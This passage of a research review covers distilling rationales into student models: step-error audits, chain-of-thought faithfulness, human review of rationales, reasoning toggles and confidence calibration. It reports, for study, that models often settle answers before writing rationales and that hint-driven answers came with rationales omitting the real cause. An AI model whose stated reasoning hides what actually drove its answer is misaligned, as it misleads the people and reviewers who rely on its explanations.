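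Teacher weakness does not seem to explain the student's worse reasoning, because a weaker teacher raised the student's step errors less. Qwen3-14B makes more errors than DeepSeek, with 31.5% of its steps wrong on a 500-question sample, and more of its rationales were hinted (11%). When Qwen3-14B wrote the rationales, the student's majority-vote accuracy rose to 78.8% and its step errors rose to 41.1%, about half the rise in step errors that DeepSeek's rationales caused.

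Jiang and colleagues think the student learns to write like an expert without the knowledge to back up each claim. This could explain the result for the weaker teacher, because a much stronger teacher makes claims that go further beyond what the student knows.

Keeping only rationales with correct answers doesn't solve the problem. Every training rationale already ended in the correct answer, and the student still got worse at reasoning. Filtering the student's output the same way doesn't help much either. On the 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, the error rate in the rationales rose from 22.1% to 37.5%, and the trained student's rationales contained an average of 2.3 wrong steps. Such errors can leave the answer unchanged, as when the student makes a false statement about an option it would have rejected anyway. Developers often use one model's rationales to train the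 next, and a filter on answers would let most of these errors through.

### Other students and subjects

The researchers repeated the experiment with four other students, using 500 questions and a single answer per question.

| Student | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Step errors before | Step errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6 | 74.4 | 29.7 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 | 80.8 | 31.5 | 37.9 |
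| Qwen3-32B | 81.8 | 84.2 | 22.8 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8 | 73.6 | 31.2 | 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6 | 67.6 | 56.5 | 49.1 |

The larger Qwen models show the same pattern, with a smaller rise in step errors. Qwen3-32B answered only 12 more questions correctly, while its step errors rose by 7.8 points. Mistral-7B improved on both accuracy and step errors, probably because it had so little medical knowledge that it gained some from the teacher's rationales. Calibration figures exist only for Qwen3-8B.

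The result also depends on the subject. On MedMCQA, another medical exam set, Qwen3-8B's accuracy stayed at about 59.5% after the MedQA training, while its step error rate rose from 32.2% to 49.5%. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, a student model trained on science rationales improved from 92.6% to 94.6% accuracy, and its step error rate barely changed, from 9.2% to 8.6%. The science rationales are short and closely tied to the answer.

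### From clinical cases to passages

None of these datasets supplies a source passage, and the audit doesn't include reading-based medical sets such as PubMedQA. A MedQA question gives the patient's symptoms, but the model has to supply the medical facts itself. Most of the errors the experts found were false medical statements. In reading comprehension the passage contains the facts, so a student model should be less likely to make them up. BoolQ rationales are also short, like those on ARC-Challenge, so the damage to the reasoning would probably be smaller.

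In medical question answering, too, the label is only weakly linked to the rationale, and the link is weaker still when the label is just yes or no.

In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the BoolQ experiments, ran a similar experiment but gave the model a document. The questions are about scientific papers and have short answers, such as a name, a number, or yes or no. Unlike Jiang and colleagues, they also included a student trained on answers alone.

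The students were copies of Qwen3-4B. One learned to copy a teacher's filtered rationales. Others learned by on-policy distillation, where the student writes its own response and learns to match the probabilities the teacher would have given each token. The researchers then edited the fact in each paper that settles the question. For example, if a paper reports that a method beat its baseline, the edited version might report that the method did worse, which changes the right answer from yes to no.

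| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy on edited papers | Kept the old answer after the edit | Claims that the paper supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 69.8 |
| Answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 67.5 |
| Teacher's rationales | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 64.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 57.0 |
| On-policy, teacher shown the key evidence | 60.6 | 52.6 | 14.8 | 76.0 |

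Compared with training on answers alone, training the student to copy rationales raised accuracy by 1.2 points. It also lowered the share of supported claims by 3.3 points and made the student 5.9 points more likely to keep its old answer when the paper no longer supported it. So the medical pattern also appears in reading, though it is much milder, and on-policy distillation made it worse.

Students ignored the edit more often on questions where they already leaned towards the original answer without seeing the paper. On-policy distillation raised the rate of sticking with the old answer by about 5 points where that leaning was weakest and by 20 where it was strongest. This is a concern for BoolQ-style training, because a model has probably already read the Wikipedia pages. It could learn to answer from memory and then write a rationale that appears to be based on the passage. Answering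 from memory works for hockey results but not for a contract, where the answer depends on the exact wording.

In the last row of the table, the teacher saw exactly which text settled the question, and the student improved on all four measures. The same method could be used with datasets like MultiRC, where people have marked the evidence. Training on each question twice, once with the original paper and once with an edited one that supports a different answer, also helped. It recovered 66% of the accuracy that on-policy distillation had lost on edited papers.

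### Does the rationale drive the verdict?

A rationale can contain true statements and still have nothing to do with how the model chose its answer. Researchers call a rationale faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. One way to test faithfulness is to ask the model for an answer before and after it writes the rationale. If the answer never changes, the rationale may have had no effect on it.

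Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, did this with eight models on five multiple-choice sets, including yes/no questions from StrategyQA and questions from the Law School Admission Test. Distilled models, which learned from the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1, changed their first answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

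The distilled models seem to use the rationales they write. But they were also much less certain before reasoning, probably because their training had always let them reason first, so some of the changed answers replaced a guess. The instruction-tuned models often reached the same final accuracy while hardly using their rationales.

Jiang and colleagues found a smaller shift in the same direction. Before writing anything, the untrained student gave its eventual answer a probability of 0.75, while the trained student gave its eventual answer 0.64. The trained student relied on its reasoning a little more, even though that reasoning contained more errors.

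A rationale can affect a model's answer and still leave out the real reason for it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a line to some questions claiming that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option, which they had picked at random, and then looked at cases where the model switched to that option. In the smaller distilled models, confidence in that option often rose as the rationale went on, even though the rationale never mentioned the professor.

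Models not trained on rationales often settle yes/no questions before they start writing. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five instruction-tuned models on four two-option tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. A simple classifier could usually predict the final answer from the model's internal activations just before the rationale began. It did worst on logic puzzles, where the models needed their reasoning most. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, replacing the rationale with an ellipsis changed the answer at most 20% of the time.

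The researchers also pushed the model's activations towards the wrong answer while it was writing. In one case, this led the model to call an implausible sentence plausible, and it justified that answer by falsely writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

Easy reading questions probably resemble the sports task more than the logic puzzles. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026), which tested question answering from fixed evidence, reports that corrupting a rationale need not change the answer when the text states the answer directly. Bhambri and colleagues' student models, which wrote irrelevant facts and then answered correctly, are an extreme case. Even without training on rationales, models in *SCOP* (2025), a test of reading comprehension, sometimes answered correctly but picked the wrong supporting sentences. GPT-4o did this over seven times as often on questions that needed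 inference as on questions that only needed finding a fact.

### SCOTT: training a student to follow its rationale

Developers can train a student model to depend on its rationale. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested an early method, SCOTT, on four question-answering datasets without passages, including the true/false set CREAK. The teacher was GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, and the students were T5 models with 3 billion.

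They started from a problem with teachers. Of 100 rationales that GPT-3 wrote for yes/no questions, 37 didn't justify the answer. Asked why someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries, GPT-NeoX explained that "The back is not a fruit." To get better rationales, the researchers had the teacher choose each word t by the highest value of

log P(t | correct answer) + log [P(t | correct answer) / P(t | wrong answer)]

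where both probabilities also depend on the question and the text so far. The second term rewards words that are more likely when the teacher has the correct answer in its prompt than when it has a wrong one. This discourages filler that would fit either answer. The strawberry rationale then explained that the spine supports the body. Human judges found that 63% of these rationales supported the answer, up from 48% with ordinary generation.

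The students also trained on counterfactual rationales. For each question, the teacher wrote a rationale for a wrong answer, and the student learned to give that wrong answer after reading it. A marker word in the input distinguished these examples from the ordinary ones. Since the same question led to different answers depending on the rationale, the student couldn't do well by ignoring the rationale.

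The trained students' rationales were more useful to a separate model that tried to predict their answers, and their accuracy was about the same as other students'. A more direct test replaced half the words in a student's own rationale at random. A student trained on human-written rationales lost as little as 1.1 points, so its answers depended little on what it wrote. SCOTT students lost more, and they also gained more when given a better rationale. Larger students were more accurate but followed their rationales less, so today's much bigger models may follow theirs even less.

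Applying this to passages would teach the student to trust a misreading. A counterfactual rationale about the Sharks would claim that they won in 2016, and the student would learn to answer "yes" even with the correct passage in front of it. Editing the passage, as in the experiment on scientific papers, seems safer because the student always learns to follow the text.

### Checking a verdict by reading the justification

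Suppose a clerk reviews a model's yes/no verdicts on contracts by reading the model's rationale instead of the contract. If the rationale doesn't determine the verdict, a sensible rationale is little evidence that the verdict is right. If the rationale is often wrong even when the verdict is right, the clerk will either reject correct verdicts or get used to ignoring errors.

People already defer to suggestions that come without reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

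Rationales don't reliably fix this. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates answers to hard science and maths problems and paid them a bonus for judging each answer correctly. Half of the answers were wrong.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 |
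| Answer and the model's reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7 | 46.9 |

The model's reasoning led people to accept more correct answers, but they accepted just as many wrong ones. Arguments on both sides helped people reject wrong answers, although this improved only about seven judgments out of roughly a hundred compared with seeing the answer alone. When participants found the model's reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and were right 56% of the time.

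The researchers deliberately chose problems that the participants couldn't solve. Someone checking a reading-comprehension answer can usually consult the passage, which makes a flawed rationale much more useful. If the rationale claims that the Sharks won the 2016 final, they can catch the mistake in seconds, while a bare "yes" gives them nothing to compare with the passage.

People can be good at finding errors in a model's reasoning when it is easy to follow. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted single errors in GPT-5's reasoning and asked 50 people to find them. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the clean examples (probably 21 of 22 and 2 of 26, given the study's size). When the reasoning set out a plan first, they found 57.1% of the errors and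 raised false alarms on 19.2% of the clean examples, yet more of them preferred that format. None of the errors in the plain format came from the reading questions, so the result may not hold for reasoning about passages.

After distillation, errors in a rationale can still be a sign that the answer is wrong. In the medical audit, 37.5% of the trained student's steps were wrong on questions that both versions answered correctly, compared with 74.8% on questions that both got wrong. The judge could see the correct answer, which probably widened that gap. But a checker would still learn something about whether the answer is right by counting errors, as long as they don't reject every rationale that contains an error.

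A rationale is least useful when the mistake is an omission. Suppose clause 4 of a lease allows subletting and clause 19 forbids it for commercial tenants. Asked whether a commercial tenant may sublet, a model could quote clause 4 accurately and wrongly answer "yes". A reader could find the mistake only by checking the rest of the lease.

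## Reasoning switched on and off in large models

Most of the fine-tuned students described so far had 32 billion parameters or fewer. The largest commercial models are much better at reading comprehension, and some let the user turn reasoning off, so researchers can compare one model's answers to the same questions with and without a rationale.

As with Lynx, switching reasoning on and off tests the effect of generating reasoning, so it can't show whether training on rationales works better than training on labels.

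### Where prompting for a rationale helps

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared a chain-of-thought prompt with a prompt for the answer alone, with 1,218 comparisons in total. Asking for a rationale raised scores by an average of 14.2 points in symbolic tasks (such as tracking a coin through a series of flips), 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logical reasoning. Across all other categories, including reading comprehension, the average score was 56.8 with a rationale and 56.1 without.

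They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets and saw the same split. The gain reached 66.9 points on grade-school word problems, but there was little or no gain on the three datasets that the paper classifies as reading comprehension. Those three are weak evidence about reading passages, because two are the ARC science exams, which have no passages, and the third consists of law school admission questions.

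Their explanation separates planning from execution. Giving a model a written plan for a maths problem and asking for the answer straight away recovered little of the gain from reasoning. Most of the gain came from carrying out the plan step by step. The question about the San Jose Sharks requires almost no execution, because the model only has to find one sentence and draw one inference. Comparing field goals requires more, which fits Lynx's large gains from reasoning on the passages that need arithmetic.

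However, switching reasoning on significantly improved 10 of the 14 models on StrategyQA, the yes/no dataset on which rationale-first training had lowered a small GPT-3 student's accuracy by ten points. Strong models also gained more than weak ones on a group of datasets that includes law school questions and murder mysteries. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.0%, while Llama 2 7B's rose only from 37.2% to 37.6%. A rationale seems to help with questions like these when the model can write a good one.

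### The LSAT, with thinking on and off

The clearest test on passages uses the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Its reading comprehension section asks five-option questions about long passages. Its logical reasoning section uses short texts and might ask what an argument assumes. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave both sections to eight reasoning models, but only GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 could run with thinking off.

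The main set has 1,037 questions from ten past tests, and the models received one question at a time. The last two columns count the questions that a model got right in only one of the two modes.

| Model and section | Thinking on | Thinking off | Difference | Right only with thinking | Right only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, logic (633) | 97.9 | 94.0 | 3.9 | 28 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4, reading (404) | 97.8 | 97.5 | 0.2 | 5 | 4 |
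| GPT-5, logic (633) | 99.1 | 95.3 | 3.8 | 26 | 2 |
| GPT-5, reading (404) | 98.5 | 95.8 | 2.7 | 12 | 1 |

Ku applied McNemar's test, which is based only on the questions in those last two columns and checks whether the split could be due to chance. Both logic results are significant (p < 0.001), as is GPT-5's reading gain (p = 0.003). Claude's reading result is not significant, since the nine questions split five to four, as evenly as possible.

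Ku concludes that thinking helps logical inference more than text comprehension. The Claude results support this well, but the GPT-5 results support it only weakly. GPT-5's gains in the two sections differ by about one point, and a rough calculation from the counts gives a margin of error of more than two points on that difference.

Both models were also close to the ceiling without thinking. Claude missed only 10 of the 404 reading questions, so thinking could have added at most 2.5 points. GPT-5 missed 17, and thinking cut that to 6, a small gain in accuracy but almost two thirds fewer errors. The ceiling doesn't fully explain Claude's result, though, because thinking cut its logic errors from 38 to 13 but its reading errors only from 10 to 9.

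The ten past tests predate the models' training cutoffs, so the models may have seen the questions. Ku therefore repeated the experiment on a 2025 test released after every cutoff. It has only 77 questions, 27 of them on reading. Both models got all 27 right with thinking on, and each missed one with thinking off. Turning thinking off lowered Claude's logic score from 98% to 88%, a larger drop than on the older tests, but a difference of only five questions.

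With thinking off, the models may still have reasoned in their visible replies. Their scores with thinking on match those from Ku's plainest prompt, which asks for the answer and doesn't forbid an explanation. If they got the same prompt with thinking off, the gap between a rationale and a bare verdict could be larger than the table shows.

Ku also tested two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's rationales. They wrote long rationales in the same format as DeepSeek-R1 but scored 56.7% and 63.2% overall, against its 97.7%. One question concerns an argument about playing cards and paper currency that works only if the cards were made of paper. DeepSeek-R1 identified that assumption, while the 7-billion-parameter model discussed whether cards were available in Massachusetts before 1690 and chose the wrong option. Ku did not compare the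 small models with versions trained only on answer labels, so these scores don't show whether the rationales helped.

### Choosing the next sentence in three languages

Chavan and Mostow (2025), in *Testing Cross-Lingual Text Comprehension in LLMs Using Next Sentence Prediction*, used an easier text but a harder language. Their passages are three to ten sentences from African children's storybooks in English, Swahili and Hausa, which has much less text online. The model chooses which of two sentences comes next in the story, and the wrong option comes from later in the same book. Like a yes/no question, the task has two possible answers, and the correct one depends on the passage.

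Each cell shows accuracy on 1,000 questions, first when the model gave only a letter and then when it explained its reasoning before answering.

| Language | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.5, then 83.0 | 82.7, then 80.2 | 82.6, then 82.3 |
| Swahili | 77.6, then 74.5 | 77.2, then 71.1 | 68.4, then 73.0 |
| Hausa | 76.2, then 75.9 | 74.4, then 71.3 | 60.6, then 65.4 |

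Reasoning raised the scores of Llama, the weakest model, by almost five points in each of the two African languages. It lowered the scores of the two stronger models in five of their six comparisons. With 1,000 questions, a change of two or three points could easily be chance, so the solid results are Llama's two gains and Gemini's six-point loss in Swahili. Zhu and colleagues' difficulty rule predicts a gain when the starting score is below 84%. All nine starting scores were below that level, but only three rose.

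Chavan and Mostow describe the losses as overthinking. In one Hausa story, the narrator likes milk, the father likes apples and the narrator likes sweet lemons. In the next line, the father likes bread. GPT-4 and Gemini both chose this line when they answered directly, but when they reasoned first, they called it repetitive and preferred a sentence in which the whole family likes a fried snack. The correct answer is defined as the line that came next in the book, so a model can lose points for choosing another sensible continuation.

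Llama's gains may come from being able to translate the Hausa before choosing an answer, since its rationales include its own translations. When it mistranslated, it also answered wrongly. In one case it misread a sentence about climbing as one about praying and based its explanation on divine intervention. If translation explains the gains, the rationales work more like intermediate results in a maths problem than like ordinary reading, and there is little reason to expect the same gain on an English contract.

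### Does reasoning make a model better calibrated?

Two 2025 papers seem to contradict each other on confidence. One of them, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built from the same four base models. After answering each question, the models placed their confidence in one of ten bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without passages, Qwen2.5-32B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 12.9 points, while a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's rationales had 4.2, with almost the same accuracy.

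The count of 33 is slightly uncertain because the published scores for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to three decimals on every dataset, which looks like a copying error. The other four models show the same pattern, so the conclusion probably still holds.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, report that longer reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash more overconfident. They gave the model 300 statements from United Nations climate reports and asked it to guess whether the scientists who wrote the reports had marked each one as low, medium, high or very high confidence. As the model's thinking budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens, its average guess went from 6% to 21% above the scientists' average. A second set, on how sure experts are that various substances cause cancer, showed the same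 trend.

This is a different quantity from the one Yoon and colleagues measured. Gemini estimated how confident climate scientists are in a claim, but never reported its confidence in that estimate. A model could overestimate scientists' confidence in every claim and still correctly assign low confidence to its own estimates. More thinking made Gemini overestimate scientists' confidence, which is a problem, but not a failure of calibration in the sense of ECE.

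Lacombe and colleagues also let Gemini search the web, which raised accuracy from about 45% to 88%, far more than any thinking budget did. They take this to mean that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But the published reports include each label in brackets after its statement, so Gemini could have found the answers directly by searching.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, come closest to settling the matter. They asked models for a confidence from 0 to 100 in their own answers and varied the reasoning effort of two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, from low to high. The effect depended on whether the extra reasoning improved the answers:

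- On GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and ECE fell by 5.5.
- On StrategyQA, neither changed much.
- On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by more.

They also separately analyzed the questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on these questions is zero by definition, so ECE equals the model's average confidence in its wrong answers. That confidence rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude from low to high effort.

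| Paper | Confidence in what | What changed | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | The model's own answer | Reasoning model instead of ordinary model | Better calibrated |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Experts' confidence in a claim | Longer thinking budget | Claims overrated more |
| Mei and colleagues | The model's own answer | Higher reasoning effort | Better where accuracy rose, worse where it had levelled off |

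Differences in tasks and measures explain most of the disagreement. Yoon and colleagues compared models that reason at length with models that don't, whereas the other two groups compared more reasoning with less. When Yoon and colleagues forced their reasoning models to continue by adding "Wait" to the end of a rationale, calibration did not reliably improve either. The findings still conflict on factual questions without passages, where Yoon and colleagues found that stated confidence became more accurate as a rationale went on, while Mei and colleagues found that it became less accurate with more reasoning effort. This may be because SimpleQA is much harder than TriviaQA.

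### What kind of rationale helps confidence

The ordinary models in Yoon and colleagues' experiment also wrote rationales, but these were short and went straight to an answer. The reasoning models' rationales included alternatives, expressions of doubt and backtracking. To find out what mattered, the researchers edited the rationales of the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and had it answer again from the edited text. The table shows the results on TriviaQA. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random confidence scores would give 0.5.

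| Rationale the model had | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7 | 4.2 | 0.782 |
| Without hedging words such as "maybe" | 72.6 | 10.9 | 0.837 |
| Only the steps that support the answer | 73.1 | 16.1 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7 | 15.0 | 0.689 |

Removing the detours from the reasoning did not change accuracy but nearly quadrupled ECE, to about the same level as with no rationale. In rationale-first training on passages, a teacher that writes two to five sentences in support of a known label also produces rationales without detours, so a student trained on them would probably not learn to state its confidence better.

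These results use confidence that the model states in words, and measuring confidence differently can reverse the finding. When confidence was read from the verdict token, reasoning before the verdict raised ECE for Yaldiz and colleagues and lowered recall at strict thresholds in the checker experiments. That token mostly repeats the rationale's conclusion, while a model that has to state a number can still take into account doubts from earlier in the rationale.

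None of the three calibration papers tested questions about a passage. Considering other candidate answers can reveal gaps in a model's knowledge of trivia, but it may be less effective at revealing that the model misread the passage.

### Sounding cautious

Hedging in a rationale also affects the people who read it. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) checked whether the caution in a model's wording matches its internal confidence. A judge model scored how decisive each step of a rationale sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated internal confidence in several ways, including from token probabilities and the model's hidden states.

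One study compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with versions of each trained on DeepSeek-R1's long maths and science rationales. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, Llama's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after training, while its internal confidence rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89 by one estimate and from 0.74 to 0.79 by another. Qwen's decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, and its internal confidence stayed above 0.8. The trained versions had picked up DeepSeek-R1's hesitations and self-corrections with no matching drop in internal confidence.

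In a second comparison, distillation instead brought a model's wording closer to its confidence. Qwen3-8B, which already reasons at length, hedged a lot even though its token probabilities were very high. A version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 used more decisive wording and had lower token probabilities. On a set of legal tasks, the score for how well wording matched confidence rose from 0.59 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. Distillation seems to move a student towards its teacher's style, and whether that makes the student's wording match its confidence better depends on how it wrote before.

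Neither comparison shows whether confidence matched correctness. But they suggest that a clerk who checks a model's decisions on contracts by reading its rationales shouldn't rely on words like "perhaps" to find the doubtful decisions.

### Separate estimates before and after reasoning

Confidence can also be a training target. In *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), a model states one probability of success before it reasons and another after it answers. *CALIBER* argues that these are different quantities, because before reasoning the model can only estimate how often it solves questions like this one, while afterwards it can judge the particular answer it has written.

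The training is reinforcement learning, with several attempts at each problem. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and six are right. The target for the first estimate is 0.75 in all eight attempts. The target for the second is 1 in the six correct attempts and 0 in the other two. Each estimate p earns a reward of 1 − (p − t)², where t is its target. If an answer has a true probability q of being right, the average reward for the second estimate is

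1 − (p − q)² − q(1 − q)

Only the middle term depends on p, and it vanishes when p = q, so the model does best by reporting the true probability. Additional rewards for correct answers and for the right output format keep the model from giving bad answers and honestly reporting low confidence in them.

The first estimate was hard to train alongside the rest. The algorithm learns from differences between attempts at the same problem, and all eight attempts share one target. If the model gives nearly the same first estimate each time, the rewards are nearly identical and the algorithm has almost nothing to learn from. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained the first estimate alone for the first 400 of the 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model, and for the first 100 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

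The table gives the ECE, in points, of the confidence estimate made after reasoning. "Best single estimate" is the lowest ECE among four methods that ask for confidence only once.

| Test | 7B, correctness reward only | 7B, best single estimate | 7B, CALIBER | 30B, correctness reward only | 30B, best single estimate | 30B, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (as in training) | 21.1 | 5.9 | 2.8 | 16.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
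| GPQA | 60.9 | 12.7 | 9.3 | 40.0 | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| TriviaQA | 31.7 | 12.1 | 8.2 | 41.8 | 11.9 | 11.1 |
| SimpleQA | 78.9 | 46.4 | 29.6 | 94.2 | 37.4 | 39.9 |

Rewarding only correct answers left stated confidence almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.5 on maths, so learning to reason doesn't in itself produce good confidence. Adding any reward for calibration helped a lot. CALIBER's gain over the best single estimate was large for the smaller model but uneven for the larger one, and its accuracy on maths was 0.9 and 1.6 points lower than with the correctness reward alone. The maths figures are probably slightly optimistic, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which training checkpoint to report.

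Swapping the two targets is a better test of the idea because the model still gives two estimates. On the three question sets unlike the training data, the swapped version had a higher ECE at both model sizes. On maths, it did slightly better at 7 billion parameters and clearly worse at 30 billion.

Reasoning changed the 7-billion-parameter model's confidence surprisingly little. Across the three unfamiliar sets, its confidence rose by about 5 points on average when the answer was right and fell by about 4 when it was wrong.

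A confidence estimate made before reasoning would be useful for reading comprehension because the model could skip the rationale when its confidence is high. Thinking changed whether Claude was right on only nine of the 404 LSAT reading questions, so most of that thinking was unnecessary. It is hard, though, to tell beforehand which questions need it. The method that asked for confidence only before reasoning had a low ECE on maths at 30 billion parameters, but its AUROC was 0.508, so its confidence scores barely separated the questions the model got right from those it got wrong.
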